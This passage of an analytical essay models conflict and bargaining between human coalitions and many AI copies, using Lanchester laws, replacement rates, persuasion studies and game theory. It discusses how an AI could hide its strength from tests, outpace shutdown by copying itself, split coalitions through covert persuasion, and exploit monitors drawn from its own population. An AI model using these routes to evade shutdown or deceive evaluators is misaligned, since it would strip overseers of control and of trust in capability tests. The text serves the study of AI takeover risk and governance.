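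The nearest thing to a threshold comes from bargaining theory. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, derived a condition under which people could remain as well off as they were before AI, but nobody has measured the quantities in it. Any calculation therefore has to use invented numbers, which can show how the threshold moves but not where it lies. A real estimate would require at least these measurements:

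- the strength of one AI copy, meaning one running instance of the system, relative to one person (R)
- the number of copies
- the number of people who oppose them, and how many of those can act at once
- the synergy coefficient on each side
- the cost of losing for each side, relative to the benefit of winning
- the rate at which each side replaces its losses

### One million people against 100,000 copies

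Suppose a million people oppose 100,000 copies of an AI, where defeating a copy means shutting it down or cutting it off. The people outnumber the copies ten to one. Under the square law, they win if each copy is less than 100 times as strong as a person, and under the linear law, if each is less than 10 times as strong. With 200,000 copies, these thresholds fall to 25 and 5.

The AI is much stronger as many copies than as one individual. Under the linear law, 100,000 copies with a strength of 10 each are equivalent to one individual with a strength of a million. Under the square law, 100,000 copies with a strength of 100 each are equivalent to one individual with a strength of a trillion.

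A million people could rarely all act at the same time. Suppose that only q of the n people can act at once, while all c copies can. The same reasoning as for a crowd around one individual then gives

R* = (2qn − q²) / c²

If 100,000 people can act at once, the threshold is 19 rather than 100. If only 10,000 can, it is about 2.

| Conditions | Threshold for each copy's strength |
|---|---|
| Square law, everyone can act | 100 |
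| Square law, 100,000 people can act at once | 19 |
| Linear law | 10 |
| One-to-one fighting with protective skill | 3.2 |
| Square law, 10,000 people can act at once | 2.0 |

Synergy may favour the AI. If disagreements halve the people's combined strength, the linear-law threshold falls from 10 to 5. Copies of one system may have no such disagreements. Salib and Goldstein (2026) note in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. They would then also avoid the free-riding that weakens large groups of people. But identical copies tend to make identical mistakes, so a trick that works against one may work against all of them.

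Whether either side would choose to fight depends partly on how much it would lose if defeated. Suppose strengths add and the ratio form gives each side's chance of winning. If the AI would lose twice as much from defeat as it would gain from victory, the million people can deter it until each copy is 20 times as strong as a person. An AI with backups elsewhere may have much less to lose. If it would lose only a tenth of what it could gain, deterrence fails once each copy is as strong as a person. People who would lose ten times what they could gain should start a fight only if each copy is weaker than a person.

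Machines could also gain the advantage in numbers. ScienceBlog's *Next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes how defence analysts apply the square law to cheap robotic aircraft. A crewed Chinese J-20 fighter costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as one type of robotic fighter, so a force could buy 4.7 robots for the price of each J-20. By the square law, each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective as a robot to match them.

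### Replacement by copying

Lanchester's equations assume that neither side replaces its losses. This assumption suits people, who take many years to raise and train, better than it suits software, which can start again on any suitable computer. Suppose that each person disables b copies a day, and that the AI restores r copies a day. Under the square law the numbers change as follows:

dc/dt = r − b × n

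dn/dt = −R × b × c

The number of copies falls only if n is greater than r/b. If it takes a person 100 days to disable one copy, b is 0.01. If the AI restores 5,000 copies a day, the coalition needs more than 500,000 people. A coalition of 400,000 disables at most 4,000 copies a day, so the number of copies does not fall, however weak each copy is.

In a larger coalition, only the members above the minimum reduce the number of copies. Writing the equations in terms of n − r/b removes the replacement term and leaves the ordinary square law, so the threshold is

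R* = ((n − r/b) / c)²

The table applies this to a million people and 100,000 copies.

| Copies restored per day | Minimum coalition | Threshold for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100 |
| 2,500 | 250,000 | 56 |
| 5,000 | 500,000 | 25 |
| 7,500 | 750,000 | 6.3 |
| 9,000 | 900,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | No progress at any strength |

If disabling replacement copies occupies half of the coalition, the threshold falls by three quarters. Even after it wins, the coalition must keep 500,000 people on duty to disable each day's replacements unless it stops the source of new copies.

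Replacement is even harder to overcome when people fight the copies one-to-one. Only 100,000 people can then fight 100,000 copies at a time, and they disable 1,000 copies a day. If the AI restores 500 a day, the number of copies falls towards 50,000 and levels off there, because fewer copies mean fewer fights, and so fewer are disabled. Having more people waiting to fight does not change this, and those who fight continue to suffer losses.

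Delay raises the threshold if existing copies can earn money or build hardware to run more copies. If their number grows by 1% a day, it doubles about every 70 days. At that rate, 100,000 copies become a million in about 230 days, and the number of people needed to stop the growth rises from at least 100,000 to at least a million.

### Strength depends on the task

All these calculations treat R as one number, but current AI systems are much stronger at some tasks than at others. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. If that percentage is the AI's chance of winning in the ratio form, R is about 0.7. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the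 best agent scored 2.5%, which gives an R of about 0.026. By this measure R rose 27-fold in 13 months, so an estimate of the AI's strength could be badly out of date by the time anyone used it.

Other tests give different results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task from its own work. Fable 5.2 scored an average of 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported that the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at tasks with a simulated humanoid. In chess, an engine rated 3500 would have an R of about 56 against a world champion rated 2800.

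Averaging an AI's relative strengths across tasks would not give a useful value of R. Suppose an AI is 50 times as strong as a person at breaking into computers and half as strong at physical work. If it can win by hacking alone, the factor of 50 matters most. If it also has to repair power lines, its weakness at physical work may give people more leverage than outnumbering it does.

A large advantage in ability may also produce a smaller advantage in results. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports simulations that compare a superintelligent agent with weaker ones. In an easy task, the superintelligent agent did only about twice as well, no matter how large the gap in intelligence. In the hardest digital task, a thousandfold gap produced a 77-fold advantage, which chokepoints reduced to 18-fold. In a physical task, chokepoints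 reduced the advantage from 82-fold to 43-fold. Because the agents were simulated, these results do not show how much real chokepoints would help.

An AI may also have reason to hide its strength. In Mohseni's model, people would halt a highly capable AI if they recognized it. Suppose that continuing to operate is worth 100 units to the AI and that tests have an 80% chance of exposing an attempt to hide its strength. The AI then benefits from hiding if it gives up less than 20 units to do so. If very capable AIs are also fairly rare, all of them hide their strength, including those that share human goals, and people learn nothing about R from the tests. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that war is more likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, so each side may misjudge its chances.

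### Persuasion as a way to split a coalition

A ruler can stay in power by turning two groups against each other, and an AI might do the same by talking to people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the studies on British policy issues, AI shifted people's views by about 14 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. Elite debaters shifted them by about 8 points and professional fundraisers by about 7. None of the 275 debaters and laypeople had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

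This advantage seems to come from how much information AI can provide. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and wrote each reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

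AI is much less persuasive when it has to wait for a subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. One openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

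The main obstacle was a lack of opportunities to persuade people. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the platform, 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. The conversations moved views by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion can therefore work once people are discussing the relevant subject, which they would probably do often in a conflict with AI.

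If persuasion kept 21% of the million people at home, the square-law threshold would fall from 100 to 62, whereas keeping 1% at home would lower it only to 98. The effect could be much larger in a coalition that needs every member. In the earlier case of six people who all have to turn up, each should come only if every other member is at least about 80% likely to come. If that likelihood starts at 85%, the coalition survives a drop of 1 percentage point but collapses after a drop of 21.

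Deciding to risk one's life differs greatly from forming an opinion about policy, and people may refuse to listen to an AI that they know is their opponent. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. But an AI may need to create doubt for only a few days, and it could concentrate on the few people who control weapons or data centres. People could also use persuasive AI to recruit for their own coalition.

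### The argument from the number of copies

Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could defeat people without being more intelligent than they are. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky estimates that its developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and grow to number in the billions.

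Several hundred million copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If all working-age people opposed them, there would be 10 to 20 people for each copy, so the linear-law threshold would be 10 to 20, and copies with only human ability would lose. But if only 1% of working-age people took part, each of them would face 5 to 10 copies. The argument therefore depends on the initial number of copies, how quickly they could multiply, and how many people would act.

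Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies coordinate with each other and want to overthrow humanity. His argument also requires copies that can do remote work as well as people. A score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index suggests that AI had not fully reached that level by November 2026, though it was much closer than a year earlier. The ability to work remotely also doesn't give the copies the physical means to fight, but Karnofsky argues that they could recruit human helpers, operate robots and military equipment, and design weapons.

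### Electricity and computing hardware as a veto

One reply to Karnofsky is that people could switch off the computers. Under the square law, shutting down half of the 100,000 copies would raise the threshold for a million people from 100 to 400. Cutting the supply of chips or electricity would also stop replacements. This might take only a few technicians, so who belongs to the coalition could matter more than its size.

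Governments could also use force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. The methods range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and the paper argues that the relative ease of sabotage already deters such attempts. The proposal concerns rival states, but the same methods could also work against an AI acting on its own.

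This veto becomes less reliable as copies of the AI spread. Suppose an AI runs in one data centre, and its owner, the electricity company and the government could each shut it down. If each has an independent 50% chance of acting in time, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Now suppose copies run in ten countries and all ten governments have to act. Even if each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, there is only a 35% chance that all ten will.

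Karnofsky expects a large population of AIs to find computers that people could not easily shut down. The AIs might persuade or pay people to rent servers for them, or make it look as if they were still doing their assigned work. They might also gain the protection of a government, or enough weapons to make attacking their servers dangerous.

The threat of a shutdown may restrain an AI even if no shutdown happens. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human intervention as a setback for an AI with any goal that extends into the future. The threat works only if the AI takes the risk into account. The power to intervene is also divided among people with competing interests, some of whom may profit from keeping the AI running.

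Whoever controls the hardware may also use that power only for their own benefit. Mohseni shows that an AI can make identical suppliers compete until each receives no more than it would without a deal. Suppliers that act together avoid this, but the benefits may not reach anyone else. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group that controls computing stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent of people, while the rest of the population loses its leverage much earlier.

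### Whether other AIs would side with people

If several AIs had different goals, people might join some of them against the most dangerous one, much as small countries join alliances against a large one. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model of juntas shows why this hope is reasonable but fragile. Suppose that two AIs have 41% and 39% of all power and people have the remaining 20%. All three then survive, because if any two eliminated the third, the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker.

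However, if the AIs have exactly 40% each, they can safely unite to remove the people. The AI with 41% could also make this possible by switching off some of its copies until it matched its rival.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against relying on rivalry between AIs with different goals. Karnofsky similarly argues that a balance of power among AIs would not protect people if the AIs preferred to cooperate. Whether they would is uncertain. Two AIs that cannot trust each other face the same problem as two human allies who cannot, though the AIs may have better ways to verify promises.

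AIs that care about people could also police those that do not. In Mohseni's model, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose caring variants leave 10% of resources to people and uncaring ones leave nothing. If monitors catch a rare uncaring variant half the time and take 80% of its resources, it loses 40% on average and dies out. If they catch it only 10% of the time, it loses 8% on average, which is less than the 10% that caring variants give away, so it spreads.

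Monitoring can break down if the monitors are AIs from the same population. With an initial detection rate of 50%, uncaring variants die out if they make up less than 75% of the population. Above 75%, too few reliable monitors remain and uncaring variants take over. Monitors from outside the population would avoid this problem.

### Bargaining instead of fighting

People and AIs might not need to fight if both could gain more from a deal. Salib and Goldstein model the choice between conflict and peace when people cannot reliably control AIs and the AIs cannot reliably defeat humanity. Each side can attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

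| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore the AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If it does not attack, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is always better for people, and the same is true for the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

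Salib and Goldstein propose changing these payoffs by giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Courts could then enforce many small trades, such as computing power in exchange for medical research, though they couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue. Each side would lose the future gains from trade if it destroyed the other. In the table, peace becomes an equilibrium if trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace.

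Mutual attack would also remain an equilibrium, because fighting back is still better than ignoring an attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game in which people choose whether to trust an AI or strike first. The game has a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one, but if the AI's incentive to seize control is strong enough, only the violent one remains. Fear of a human attack can strengthen that incentive.

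Trade also requires people to have something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could remain true even if AI became better at every task, because an AI might prefer to leave less valuable work to people. They set aside the most powerful systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Mohseni models what happens as AI approaches that point.

In this model, people and an AI divide a fixed amount of resources. Let x be the share that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help. Let γ be the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the AI's maximum output. If the AI does not care about people, it will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

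x < 1 − θ + γ

In the formula Mohseni uses for human welfare, x is 1 divided by the factor by which AI makes resources more productive for people. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need a tenth of them, so x is 0.1. If the AI can produce 95% of its output without help and people can destroy 10%, the right-hand side is 0.15. This is greater than x, so people have enough leverage for such a deal.

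If the AI's output per unit of resources grows tenfold while the damage people can do stays the same, γ falls to 0.01. The right-hand side is then 0.06, and people no longer have enough leverage. Making resources 20 times as productive for people could restore it by reducing the share of resources they need to 5%. Keeping enough leverage therefore depends on people's needs shrinking faster than their ability to help or harm the AI.

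In this model, a coalition can have leverage even if it would lose a war. For example, a million people might still be able to destroy 10% of the AI's output, which could be enough to secure a deal. However, meeting the condition only makes a good deal possible. An AI with much greater bargaining power may offer people just enough to keep them working, which could be less than they had before AI.

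An AI that is gaining power cannot easily commit to keeping today's terms once it becomes stronger. People may foresee this and halt its development, even if both sides could have gained from continuing. Goldstein considers such commitment problems especially likely between people and AI. Mohseni recommends creating ways to bind AI to future terms while people can still stop it, since any later agreement would reflect the AI's greater power.

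Some objections to this pessimistic picture are reasonable. Mohseni accepts that an AI could leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. An AI that cared even slightly about people might also support them if its other goals were easy to satisfy. The model implies that an AI would need almost perfect concern for people only if the value it gained from an extra unit of resources kept growing relative to what people would gain from that unit.

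### Losing leverage without a fight

People could lose their leverage even if no AI attacked them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that human influence over society could disappear in small steps. In Mohseni's summary, governments, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, they may have less reason to serve those interests. Mohseni compares this to the finding that governments that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them.

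A general strike would stop 40% of output if people did 40% of the work, but only 2% if they did 2%. The coalition's threat to strike would then be a twentieth as strong, even if the coalition were just as large and united.

A coalition may also fail to form if people lose power gradually. Unlike an open attack, automating one more office gives people no shared signal to act on, and many of them may benefit from it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a similar process in government, where people leave more and more decisions to a superintelligent system because it performs better.

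This outcome is not inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Mohseni notes that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI could continue to depend on them. People might also prefer human workers and leaders for some roles. To find out whether human leverage is declining, Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and electricity that AI needs still depends on people, in addition to testing what AI can do.
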